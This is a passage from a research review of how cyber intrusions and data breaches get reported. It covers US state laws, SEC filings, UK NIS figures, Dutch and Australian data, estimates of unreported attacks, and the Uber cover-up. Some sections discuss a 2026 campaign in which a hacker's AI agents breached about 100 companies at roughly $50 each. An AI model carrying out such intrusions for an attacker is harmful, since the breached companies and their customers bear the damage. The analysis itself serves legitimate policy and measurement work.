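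Some of the disagreement among these studies comes from the years they cover, since identity theft seems to have fallen mainly in the first years of the laws. Some comes from their methods. Romanosky and colleagues, like Vaaler and Greenwood, used a standard form of difference-in-differences that can give biased results when states adopt a law at different times, as Kesari notes. The studies also measure different things, and none measures the reporting rate. Identity theft is an especially poor guide to intrusions in which attackers took designs or shut down a factory.

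### What determines how many breaches the public hears about

*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) came closer to measuring disclosure. The researchers used 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 listed by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit. They modeled how the number in each state depended on the provisions of its law, controlling for the size of each industry there. In 39 states, a company could skip notification if it investigated and found no reasonable likelihood of harm to customers. Those states had fewer known breaches than the others.

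This compares states at a single point in time, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But companies in states with the exemption have a legal way to stay silent, and some probably use it. The Australian ransomware victims who found no evidence of access used similar discretion.

It also matters a great deal whether officials publish the reports. In 2014 the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont posted the letters that companies had sent to customers. Only about 14% of American firms were in those four states, but Bisogni and colleagues found that the letters accounted for about 40% of the breaches on the national list that year. *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, an earlier paper by Bisogni (2016), gives a higher share of 57% because it divides all 445 letters by the 783 breaches on the list. The 40% figure is better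 because only 311 of the breaches in the letters appear separately on that year's list, which groups some smaller breaches together and dates others to 2013.

With 40% of breaches coming from 14% of firms, the public heard of about four times as many breaches per firm in those states as elsewhere, but this ratio overstates the effect of publication. Of the 445 letters, 154 went to residents of at least two of the four states. Many letters must therefore have come from companies with customers around the country, whose breaches a single state's website was enough to reveal. National companies probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Many breached firms in other states may have notified their customers as the law required without the breach becoming public.

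Breaches are also slow to come to light. Among letters that gave the relevant dates, Bisogni found that companies sent them an average of 38 days after discovering the breach and 132 days after the breach itself. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research on thousands of notifications to state attorneys general, which found that the time from attack to report lengthened significantly after 2017. Many breaches from October 2026 may therefore not appear in state records until well into 2027, and any count made before then will be too low.

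### What listed companies tell investors

Researchers can also check whether the victims of known attacks reported them, though this doesn't estimate a law's effect. In *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting*, Hajizada and Moore (2023) identified 110 attacks from 2017 to 2022 on companies listed on American stock exchanges, using Hackmageddon, a volunteer project that collects news of cyberattacks. The companies mentioned 46 of the attacks (42%) in their annual filings to the SEC.

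Hajizada and Moore also found attacks that appeared in company filings but not on Hackmageddon. In a random sample of 1,300 companies whose filings used the word "cyber", they found 20 disclosed attacks, only five of which had appeared on Hackmageddon. So a company's filing was often the only public sign of an attack. Ransomware attacks were the most likely to appear in both sources, probably because a shutdown is hard to hide. Intrusions that involved neither ransomware nor stolen personal data usually appeared in only one.

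The 42% does not measure compliance with the law, because the SEC's guidance at the time asked companies to disclose incidents that were significant to the business, and some attacks that made the news were not. Health data allow a better comparison because the duty to report is clearer. Hajizada and Moore found about 15 breaches that listed companies had reported to the federal health department, and only six of them also appeared in SEC filings. The companies that left a breach out of their SEC filings had already admitted it to one regulator, so most were probably not trying to hide it. They had probably decided that it would not matter to investors.

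Since the SEC's stricter rule took effect in December 2023, companies have had to disclose material incidents under a new heading, Item 1.05, of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely impact on the company. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by 11 February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) called this far fewer than might have been expected given the growth in attacks, and noted that the companies gave minimal detail. The number has grown since, and *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, a December 2025 study of share prices, sampled 54 companies.

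In many of the early filings, companies said the incident had not had a material impact, so they had no duty to file under Item 1.05. In May 2024 the SEC told companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents and announce others under a different heading. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that disclosed incidents on Form 8-K between April 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 15 used Item 1.05 and 26 used Item 8.01, which is for voluntary announcements. The two law firms' counts together give about three Item 1.05 filings a month up to the end of March 2024 and half that afterwards. Companies had mostly moved their announcements to Item 8.01, so counting only Item 1.05 filings would greatly exaggerate any fall in disclosure.

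Hajizada and Moore estimated from their sample that, before the rule, companies disclosed about 120 attacks in annual filings over six years, or 20 a year. The 41 companies in Greenberg Traurig's count work out to nearly 50 a year under the rule, so disclosure to investors seems to have more than doubled. But the earlier estimate is based on only 20 cases, the two figures come from different kinds of filing, and attacks may have increased in the meantime. Nobody can say how much of the rise the rule caused, because it left out no group of similar companies that could serve as a comparison.

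### Reports under the British rules

Under the British NIS Regulations, operators of essential services report serious disruptions to their sector's authority. The authorities pass the reports to the intelligence agency GCHQ, which is exempt from freedom-of-information law. For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) instead sent 22 freedom-of-information requests to the sector authorities and other public bodies. They asked how many reports each had received in 2024 and how many concerned cybersecurity.

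| Sector | All reports under the regulations | Cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 |
| Northern Ireland, all sectors | 33 | 8 |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 |
| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 |
| Health, England and Wales | 6 | 5 |
| Digital service providers | 5 | 2 |
| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 |
| Energy, Great Britain | 0 | 0 |
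| Water, Scotland | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **103** | **30** |

In the year to August 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 89 incidents it classed as significant or highly significant. Ali and Hicks infer that the regulations may be missing about two thirds of such incidents. They suspect the real gap is larger, because the NCSC's count rose to 204 in the following year, which includes the last four months of 2024.

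The 30 are not a subset of the 89, so dividing 30 by 89 does not give the share of victims that obeyed the law. The two counts cover different twelve-month periods. The NCSC also helps companies and public bodies outside the regulations, and learns of attacks from sources other than the victims. Its threshold for a significant incident differs from the sector authorities' thresholds, which also differ from one another.

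The 30 reports represent fewer than 30 attacks. Five of the seven Scottish health reports came from a single breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik, that affected several health boards. Northern Ireland's finance department said that none of its incidents was a direct cyberattack on the organization that reported it. At least one of the two reports on digital infrastructure was voluntary, since the regulator, Ofcom, received only one mandatory report all year. Only GCHQ has the files needed to work out a compliance rate, which would require checking, for each of the 89 incidents, whether the victim was covered, whether the disruption was bad enough to report, and whether a report arrived.

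The energy sector's count of zero is hard to interpret for the same reason. Energy companies may have kept incidents secret, or may have had none that interrupted supply. An intruder who copies documents or waits quietly inside a network doesn't disrupt anything, so the victim has no duty to report under the current rules. Consistent with this, all five cyber incidents in the English health figures were ransomware, while Ali and Hicks found that 5 of the 14 real attacks described in CISA's advisories for 2024 were espionage. The government's bill of November 2025 would extend the duty to events "capable of having" an adverse effect, which would cover many quiet intrusions.

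Some organizations reported more than they had to. England's health department received 54 reports, of which only six met the threshold for mandatory reporting. Water companies in England reported five cyber incidents that were below the threshold for their sector. Health bodies in particular seem to have been willing to report, perhaps because they are mostly public and have fewer investors and competitors to worry about.

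The Scottish Government's *Network and information systems incidents* (2025) shows that health boards submitted 20 reports of cyber and other incidents for 2024, 11 of them after the 72-hour deadline. The government took no formal enforcement action. Some of the 11 may have been on time in law. Under guidance from Scotland's water regulator, DWQR's *Requirements for the reporting of NIS incidents* (2024), the 72 hours start when the operator becomes aware of a reportable incident, while Ali and Hicks describe the Scottish reports as late relative to when the incident occurred. But the Scottish total for 2024 grew from 20 in February 2025 to 34 by October. If the extra 14 were late reports, the proportion that missed the deadline was much higher than 11 out of 20, though the government may instead have changed how it counted.

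Ali and Hicks struggled to get basic facts from the authorities. The Drinking Water Inspectorate refused to describe the types of attack, citing national security, and refused to review its decision. The Department for Transport also withheld the types of attack and how the attackers got in. Northern Ireland's finance department at first refused to release anything and gave overall numbers only after negotiation. Ofcom doubled its 20-day deadline while it considered whether a law-enforcement exemption applied, and answered after the researchers sent legal arguments. England's health department could not say how the ransomware attackers got in because it did not hold that information. If an authority doesn't record how an attacker got in, it is unlikely to know whether the attacker used AI.

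### Results from Europe and Australia

Dutch figures allow a rough comparison of breach reporting before and after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. The Netherlands already had a similar duty to report breaches from January 2016. The IAPP (2019), an association of privacy professionals, reports 20,881 Dutch notifications in 2018, about 15,000 of them after the GDPR took effect. The daily average therefore rose by about two thirds, from roughly 41 to 68.

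Breaches are unlikely to have increased that much within a few months, so most of the rise must come from greater willingness to report. The new law brought much higher maximum fines and wide publicity. This is probably the clearest sign that a law can increase disclosure, although there is no comparison country. The reports also cover every kind of personal data breach, including misdirected letters and lost laptops, and a company loses much less by admitting to one of those than to an intrusion.

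A DLA Piper ranking cited by the IAPP put the Netherlands first in Europe for reported breaches, ahead of Germany and the UK, which have several times its population. Dutch organizations probably did not suffer more breaches than German ones. The IAPP suggests that Dutch organizations were already used to reporting, and that many multinational companies have headquarters in the Netherlands and report breaches there that happened elsewhere. If habit is the main reason, a new law may take some years to have its full effect.

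Australia has tried a narrower duty. Since 2025, businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure have had to tell the government within 72 hours of paying a ransom. The Record reports that the turnover threshold covers about 6.5% of registered businesses, and that these businesses make up roughly half of the economy. The government acted because it thought few victims came forward voluntarily. TechSpot's *Australia becomes first country to force disclosure of ransomware payments* cites an official 2024 estimate that one in five did.

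In the eight months to January 2026, the Australian government received reports of 94 ransomware payments, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups*. Critical infrastructure operators made 19 of these reports, and between 7 and 13 businesses above the turnover threshold reported a payment each month. Companies were therefore willing to tell the government about something embarrassing even though they had little to fear from staying silent. Thomsons' *Australia's mandatory ransomware payment reporting rules* explains that until the end of 2025 the government planned to act only in the most serious cases, and that the maximum fine is A$19,800, which is small compared with many ransoms.

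The 94 reports can't show whether most payers complied or only a few without an estimate of how many ransoms Australian companies paid in those months. They also reveal little about how many intrusions took place, because victims who refused to pay had no duty to report under this law. If reports jumped after January 2026, when the government had promised routine enforcement, without a matching jump in attacks, that would suggest many payers had ignored the duty during the first phase.

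### What study would settle the question

Measuring the reporting rate requires a list of intrusions that doesn't depend on victims disclosing them. Incident-response firms and insurers have such lists, and so do police forces that have seized attackers' servers. For each intrusion on the list, researchers would check whether the victim had a duty to report it and whether the victim reported it. Since many reports are confidential, the agencies that receive them would have to match them to the list themselves or let researchers do so under secrecy rules.

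CIRCIA will give researchers a good opportunity to test whether a notification law increases reporting, because it will apply to some organizations and not others from a known date. They could use difference-in-differences on the reporting rate. Suppose covered organizations reported 20% of their intrusions to CISA before the rule and 40% after it, while similar organizations outside the rule stayed at 20%. The rule would then have raised the rate by 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need about 140 intrusions in each of the four groups (covered and uncovered organizations, before and after the rule), or 560 in total. Hajizada and Moore found only 110 attacks in six years of news about listed companies, so researchers would have to get their list of intrusions from several incident-response firms or insurers that agreed to pool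 their cases.

Australia requires businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report ransom payments, so comparing businesses just above and just below that threshold could also test whether the law increases reporting. The two groups are probably very similar, and attackers have no reason to treat them differently. If insurers' records showed that both groups paid ransoms equally often but the larger businesses reported far more of their payments, the law would be the most likely cause.

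Researchers could use either design to study AI-assisted intrusions only if the list recorded which attacks used AI. The campaign of September 2026, in which a hacker's AI agents breached about 100 companies, could serve as a small trial. The same agents attacked all the companies within a short period, so the intrusions were probably more alike than those in most samples. Researchers could check each victim against SEC filings, state breach notices and, with the agency's help, CISA's files, and then compare companies that had a duty to report with those that had none. They would have to count only reports made before the campaign reached the news, because a company that journalists have already named reveals little by confirming the breach.

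## How many intrusions go unreported

Most intrusions are probably never reported to an authority, and small companies may report only a few percent of theirs. Because unreported cases can't be counted directly, researchers estimate them from fuller records such as insurance claims, statistical models, the overlap between incomplete lists, or criminals' own files. Their estimates of the share reported range from well under 1% to perhaps half. Much of the spread comes from differences in which incidents they counted, from email fraud to ransomware, and in whether "reported" meant told to the police or made public.

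### Comparing public records with insurance claims

A company that hides an intrusion from the public may still report it to its insurer to collect on its policy. In 2022, researchers used insurance claims to measure how many incidents public databases miss. They used claims data from more than 30,000 American cyber insurance policies and a set of more than 100,000 incidents made public through news sites, company filings and similar sources. For each size of company, they compared how often insured companies made claims with how often companies in general appeared in the public data. For example, if 2 in 100 insured companies made a claim but only 2 in 10,000 companies appeared in the public data, the public data would contain one incident in a hundred.

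That is roughly what they found for the smallest companies, but nearly every incident at the largest companies seemed to be public. Because most companies are small, they estimated that public databases contain only about 3% of all incidents. Industry and type of attack made much less difference than company size. Ransomware was less likely to become public than other hacking, probably because breach laws cover stolen data but not locked computers.

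The 3% could be wrong in either direction. Insurers don't hear about intrusions that the victim never noticed or that cost too little to claim for, so the true share may be lower. But the researchers' list of companies contained far more tiny firms than the US census does, which makes small firms look less visible than they are. For retailers with revenue above about $10 million, the model estimated that more incidents had become public than had taken place, which suggests that its way of combining company size with industry doesn't suit retailers. The 3% figure counts an intrusion as hidden even if the victim reported it confidentially to the police or CISA.

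### Modeling attacks and reports separately

Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026), in *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, tried to estimate unreported crime without a fuller record, using police data on cybercrime against companies in two Swiss cantons, St Gallen and Zug. As with breach counts, the recorded rate is the chance that a company is attacked multiplied by the chance that it reports the attack. In St Gallen, 0.03% of companies reported a cybercrime in an average month. That could mean that criminals attacked 10% of companies and 0.3% of the victims reported it, or that they attacked 1% of companies and 3% of the victims reported it.

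To separate the chance of being attacked from the chance that a victim reports the attack, Bellert and colleagues looked for factors that should affect only one of them. They assumed that the period of home working during the pandemic and being a retailer made attacks more likely without changing victims' willingness to report. They assumed that a stock market listing and new data protection laws affected willingness to report but not the chance of attack. A second version of the model added company size to the factors that make attacks more likely.

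| Canton | Companies reporting per month | Estimated victims per month, first version | Estimated victims per month, with company size | Implied victims per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Gallen | 0.03% | 17.9% | 10.8% | 75–91% |
| Zug | 0.01% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 25–71% |

The last column is not in the paper. It shows the share of companies that would suffer at least one attack in a year if each month's risk were independent of the others. (The paper's introduction attaches two of the monthly estimates to the wrong canton.)

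The St Gallen figures are not believable as a rate of intrusions. The model implies that at least three quarters of all companies fall victim every year, even though most companies registered there have a single employee. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) reports that victimization rates among businesses range from about 1% to 60% depending on the study, so St Gallen would be above the top of that range. The yearly share would be lower if criminals hit the same companies month after month. The police cases are also mostly online fraud, which often requires no break-in.

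The method also has problems. Adding company size to the model cut the estimate for Zug by three quarters. For St Gallen, the margins of error of the two versions together span about 6% to 56% a month. Bellert and colleagues tested whether the circumstances they chose affected only one of the two chances, and the data clearly failed the test. The sample is also flawed. Half of the companies that reported in St Gallen were registered in other cantons, but the data leave out companies from other cantons that never reported. The model therefore treats being registered elsewhere as making a company more willing to report, when such companies are in the sample only because they reported.

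The estimator did work on simulated data, where it estimated a crime rate of 72.7% and the true rate was 72.1%. But about 60% of the simulated population had a recorded crime, so the test is weak evidence that the estimator works on data in which 0.03% do. Bellert and colleagues also call for caution, and their paper is a preliminary version. Its percentages are too unreliable to apply to intrusions.

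### Estimating from the overlap between lists

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals. Suppose they mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch 50, of which 10 have marks. The first catch evidently included about a fifth of the fish, so the lake holds about 500. With two incomplete lists of attacks, the formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of attacks on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

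The formula can be applied to the sample of listed companies that Hajizada and Moore checked, although they did not make this calculation. Company filings disclosed 20 attacks, and the media covered 11, of which 5 were also in the filings. The formula gives 20 × 11 / 5, or 44 attacks. The two sources together include only 26, so about 18 attacks would be missing from both. Elsewhere the paper counts 18 attacks in filings instead of 20, which would lower the estimated total to about 40. Because only five attacks appear in both sources, the estimate is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from the 26 known attacks to about 60.

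The formula assumes that an attack on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. This is rarely true of cyberattacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attacks shut a company down and another 100 are quiet thefts. Two lists each include 60 of the shutdowns and 10 of the thefts, independently of each other, so 36 shutdowns and 1 theft appear on both. Each list has 70 attacks, and they share 37. The formula gives 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132 attacks, when there were 200. Separate calculations for shutdowns and thefts would give the correct 100 for each, but researchers have to know which differences between attacks matter and record them.

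Hajizada and Moore's sample probably has the same bias, because a company will find it harder to leave an attack out of its filings if the attack is in the news. The true total is therefore more likely to be above 44 than below it.

Other problems make the estimate too high. Ransomware gangs publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so a list of those names would overlap little with a list of ransom payments. Researchers may also fail to match two records of the same event. In 2017, attackers breached a booking system that the travel company Sabre ran for its business partners. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that one American database recorded a single breach at Sabre, while state attorneys general recorded one for each affected company. Anyone who matched those lists by company name would find only Sabre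 on both and would greatly overestimate the number of missing breaches.

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) uses three lists of attacks on Dutch companies between 2019 and 2022: police reports, the cases of a leading incident-response firm, and gangs' leak sites. With a third list, researchers can estimate some of the dependence between lists instead of assuming there is none, and here the dependence was strong. The police knew of 48 attacks on large companies and the response firm knew of 11, of which 10 were also in police files. The two-list formula gives about 53 attacks, fewer than the 57 that appeared on at least one of the three lists. The firm may have urged its clients to go to the police, or victims may have been most likely to report the attacks that needed outside help even without urging.

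| Company size | Attacks on any list | Estimated total | Share on any list | Share known to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 250 employees) | 57 | 138 | 41% | 35% |
| Medium (51–250) | 88 | 219 | 40% | 34% |
| Small (up to 50) | 332 | 2,705 | 12% | 11% |

The paper's abstract describes the 41% and 40% as the shares reported to police, but those figures also include attacks known only from the response firm or a leak site. The last column corrects for this by dividing the police counts by the estimated totals. Meurs and colleagues consider the estimate for small companies unreliable. The estimated number of unseen attacks on these companies ranges from 751 to almost 12,000, depending on the model.

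The estimates for larger companies may also be too high. The chosen model assumes no direct link between police files and leak sites. Among attacks on large companies that the response firm did not handle, 30 were only in police files, 8 were only on leak sites, and 8 were in both. On that assumption, about 30 × 8 / 8, or 30, should be missing from both. The paper's estimate is 81, and it is not clear why. With 30 missing, the total would be 87 and the police would have known of 55% of the attacks.

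A survey by the Dutch statistics office gives a figure in between, with 48% of large victims saying they had told the police, but its results don't match the police files. The survey put the yearly risk for large companies at 3.2%, against 1.3% in the study. With about 2,600 such companies, that implies 83 attacks and about 40 police reports a year, but the police files contain 48 reports for all four years. Respondents must have counted attacks that would not be in the police data, such as failed attempts, or overstated how often they reported.

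Dutch police, prosecutors and security companies exchanged information on ransomware incidents every month in 2025, according to the Dutch NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025*. Data from many response firms should give better estimates than data from one.

### What criminals' own records reveal

Criminals usually know whom they have attacked, so investigators who get into their systems can check which victims came forward. The FBI had access to the network of Hive, a ransomware group, from late July 2022 until January 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice said Hive had targeted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries. Agents used the group's control panel to identify victims and offered decryption keys to more than 1,300 of them, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, estimated that only 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement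 during the operation, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023).

Wray's figure is one of the best available, because the FBI could compare the reports with Hive's own list instead of relying on victims' answers. It is still an estimate, and it covers only victims from the months of the operation, not all 1,500. It may be somewhat low, because FBI agents approached some victims in the middle of an attack, before they had much chance to report it, and victims abroad may have told only their local police. Bellert and colleagues cite a similar estimate, made by the American government in 2015, that 15% of cyber incidents get reported.

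Victims reported attacks much less often when the attacks involved DeadBolt, a ransomware strain that locked network storage devices and mostly hit individuals and small businesses. Meurs and colleagues give reporting rates of 2.8% to 5.1%. DeadBolt's operators were unusually easy to study because their system automatically posted a decryption key to the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger, when a victim paid. In October 2022 the Dutch police obtained 155 keys by making payments and canceling them before they went through. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) presents a record of the group's payments that may be nearly complete. Researchers studying a typical criminal group start from a single known payment address and can't tell how many others exist.

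Lists that criminals publish are much less reliable than records they meant to keep private. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency took control of the services of LockBit, another ransomware group. LockBit then opened a new leak site and padded it with earlier victims and with attacks that used other ransomware, according to the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. A researcher using the site for capture-recapture would have counted some attacks in the wrong year and attributed others to the wrong group.

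Hive's 20% is very hard to reconcile with some victim surveys. Sophos' *The role of law enforcement in remediating ransomware attacks* reports that 97% of ransomware victims in its 2024 survey had told the police or another official body. The share was 90% in Australia, where the government had estimated that only one in five victims voluntarily disclosed a ransom payment. Sophos counted reports to any official body, which explains some of the gap. Companies willing to discuss an attack with a security vendor may also be more open than others.

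People also seem to overestimate how likely they would be to report an attack. In a Dutch study of freelancers and small businesses, about 92% of those who had never had a ransomware attack said they would contact the police if it happened to them, but only about 18% of actual victims had done so.

### Why recent months look quiet

Breaches come to light late, so early counts for recent periods are too low. Avanzi and colleagues studied breach reports from eight American states that record when each breach happened. Of the breaches that companies eventually reported, at least 80% were reported within a year and 90% within a year and a half. The reports received so far suggested that breaches had declined after 2020, but when the researchers adjusted for reports still to come, they estimated that breaches had increased.

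Insurers have the same problem with late claims, and actuaries correct for it by checking how quickly reports arrived in earlier periods. Suppose that 100 reportable breaches happen every quarter, and that 30% of reports usually arrive by the end of the same quarter, 55% by the end of the next, then 70% and 80%. At the end of the year, the records would look like this:

| Quarter of the breach | Reports received | Usual share received by now | Corrected number |
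|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| April–June | 70 | 70% | 100 |
| July–September | 55 | 55% | 100 |
| October–December | 30 | 30% | 100 |

The reports received fall by more than 60% over the year although nothing has changed. The correction fixes this only if reports still arrive at the usual speed. If companies reported more slowly and only 20 reports arrived for the last quarter, the corrected number would be 67, and breaches would still seem to be falling. Because delays were getting longer, Avanzi and colleagues let the pattern of delays change over time in their model. Large breaches took longer to appear than small ones, and *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) found longer delays in finance and insurance than in education, health care or public administration.

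This correction adds only reports that will eventually arrive. To infer a trend in all breaches, Avanzi and colleagues have to assume that the share of victims who never report stays about the same. A new law can change that share quickly. They cite Australia, where breach notifications rose 712% in the first year of mandatory reporting compared with the last year of the voluntary scheme.

### Which estimates apply to AI-assisted intrusions

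None of these estimates separates AI-assisted attacks from others. The finding most likely to apply to AI-assisted attacks is that small organizations report much less often than large ones. The insurance comparison, the Dutch lists and the difference between Hive and DeadBolt all point to this. Small companies have fewer legal duties, attract less press attention and can rarely afford investigators, whatever tools the attacker uses.

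AI may lower the overall reporting rate by making small companies worth attacking. In the September 2026 campaign, the hacker spent about $50 on models per company breached. Suppose large companies report 35% of intrusions and small ones 5%. If small companies go from half of victims to 80%, the overall rate falls from 20% to 11%, even though neither group reports a smaller share of its intrusions.

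The reporting rates for ransomware apply only to AI-assisted attacks that end in a ransom demand. Ransomware victims learn of the attack from the ransom note, but victims of a quiet theft may never notice it. The rates for Hive and for large Dutch companies are therefore better treated as upper limits for quiet thefts. The share of AI-assisted intrusions reported as AI-assisted must be lower still, because the victim also has to recognize that the attacker used AI.

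Capture-recapture could in principle compare AI developers' records with incident-response firms' cases. But developers mostly hold records of accounts, which someone would have to match to victims. Attacks that use open-weight models on the attacker's own hardware could never appear in developers' records, so the method would estimate only the number of attacks made through services that developers monitor. If developers warned victims who then hired response firms, the two lists would overlap more than they would by chance, and even that estimate would be too low.

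Seized records look more promising because an AI agent that attacks companies by itself probably leaves a log of its commands on the attacker's server. Police who obtained the log could learn which companies the agent had broken into, and they would know that AI was involved without relying on the victims to recognize it. They could then check how many victims had reported the intrusion, as the FBI did with Hive. The result would cover only one campaign, probably one whose operator was careless enough to get caught.

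Forecasters of AI risk already work with weak figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how many attacks a criminal group of ten people attempts in a year. Published figures included 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 and a claim that 46% of small and medium-sized companies had suffered a ransomware attack. The paper calls one of these numbers "incredibly high" and instead starts from three or four successful attacks per criminal per year, which it assumes requires about 35 attempts each, or 350 for the group. If those three or four were only the successful attacks that victims reported, and victims reported a fifth of all successful attacks, as in the Hive case, the group would be making about 1,750 attempts a year.

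## How companies and government agencies conceal incidents

Some companies and government agencies hide intrusions that they know about. Courts, regulators and researchers have documented at least five ways of doing this, but nobody knows how common any of them is, because outsiders can't count intrusions that were successfully hidden. Concealment also accounts for only some unreported intrusions. Others go unreported because the victims never noticed them or had no duty to report them.

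| Method | Documented case | How well established | Effect on a count of intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Listed American companies that kept quiet until outsiders found the attack, 2010–2015 | Shown for 47 attacks; the motive is inferred | The attack is missing |
| Relabeling | Uber's payment to hackers as a "bug bounty", 2016 | Proved at a criminal trial | The attack looks like authorized research |
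| Delay | UK Electoral Commission, which found an attack in 2022 and announced it in 2023 | The dates are agreed; the reasons are the Commission's own | Recent periods look too quiet |
| Understatement | Unisys, which described known intrusions as a hypothetical risk | Alleged by the SEC; settled without an admission | The attack is missing or looks minor |
| No written findings | Law firms that tell investigators not to write a report | Described in interviews; frequency unknown | The attack may be counted, but not its method |

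### Silence until someone else finds out

Attacks that companies successfully conceal can't be observed, so *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines attacks that became public. It combines two databases, with dates checked against news reports and company filings, and covers 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when an outsider discovered it. In the remaining 86, an outsider discovered the attack and the company either called it immaterial or ignored the reports, which legally amounts to calling it immaterial.

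Amir and colleagues then compared each company's share price with the market as a whole after investors learned of the attack.

| Group | Attacks | Change within three trading days | Change within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then found by outsiders | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Called immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls in share price for withheld attacks are statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier working paper put the monthly falls at about 2.6% for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones. If share prices reflect damage, companies withheld the more damaging attacks. Two other measures provide weaker evidence of this. Withheld attacks averaged 4.9 on a ten-point severity index, and disclosed ones averaged 4.3. The companies' own estimates of the damage averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld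 attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but those estimates exist for only 32 attacks, and the difference could be due to chance.

Investors may also have been punishing the companies for the concealment itself, though Amir and colleagues report that their results hold after they allow for this. A harder problem is their assumption that the hidden attacks that came to light were typical of all hidden attacks. Companies might, for example, suffer 100 severe attacks and 100 minor ones and hide half of each. If outsiders uncovered 20 of the hidden severe attacks but only 5 of the hidden minor ones, 80% of the withheld attacks in the data would be severe, compared with 50% of the disclosed ones. The companies would seem to prefer hiding severe attacks even though they hid both kinds at the same rate. The study therefore shows that some companies hid serious attacks, but gives weaker support to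 the claim that they chose the worst ones to hide.

Its findings about which companies stay silent are more convincing. Companies that withheld news of attacks had an average of 10 stock analysts following them, compared with 14 for companies that disclosed attacks. The silent companies had also reported many more weaknesses in their financial controls over the previous five years. Outsiders should find hidden attacks more easily at closely watched companies, so the real difference in analyst coverage is probably larger than the measured one.

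The study also estimates how suspicious investors have to be before silence stops paying. In Dye's theory, investors mark down the shares of a silent company by the chance that it is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack. A company will disclose only if its actual loss is smaller than that markdown, so the largest loss that any company discloses should equal the markdown. The average disclosed loss was 0.72%. If disclosed losses are spread evenly from zero upward, the largest is twice the average, and dividing it by the average hidden loss gives the chance:

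2 × 0.72 / 3.56 ≈ 0.40

On this estimate, companies disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one happened. The figure is uncertain because it depends on an average of 0.72% that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it suggests that it would take a very large surge in attacks to get silent companies to disclose. If investors thought 3% of silent companies were hiding an attack, they would mark down those companies' shares by only about 0.1%. Doubling the number of attacks would raise the markdown to about 0.2%, still much less than the cost of admitting to a serious intrusion.

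Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld news of attacks. Managers were less likely to trade on the information where state law clearly required them to report the attack than where disclosure was left to their judgment. Such trading is better evidence of deliberate concealment than a fall in the share price, because a manager who trades on an attack must know about it and think that investors would care.

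### How Uber turned a breach into a bug bounty

In 2016 Uber disguised a breach using its bug bounty program, which rewards outside researchers for finding and reporting security flaws. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeal court's opinion in the criminal case against Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, gives the fullest account.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's security when the breach happened. The investigation began after a hacker in 2014 found a login key in code publicly visible on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and used it to download information on tens of thousands of drivers. Sullivan, who joined Uber in 2015, gave the FTC a presentation and testified to it about encryption. In October 2016 hackers found the same kind of key in Uber's private GitHub account and downloaded the unencrypted names and license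 numbers of about 600,000 people.

Sullivan and some of his staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as vulnerability research. Uber paid them $100,000 for signing and promising to delete the data. The hackers first signed with pseudonyms, then signed again with their real names after Uber identified them. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that they had signed. He told other employees that he had also informed Uber's top lawyer, but he had not. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted.

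The breach stayed hidden for more than a year and came out only because Uber changed its chief executive. Sullivan told the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the hack but falsely said the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

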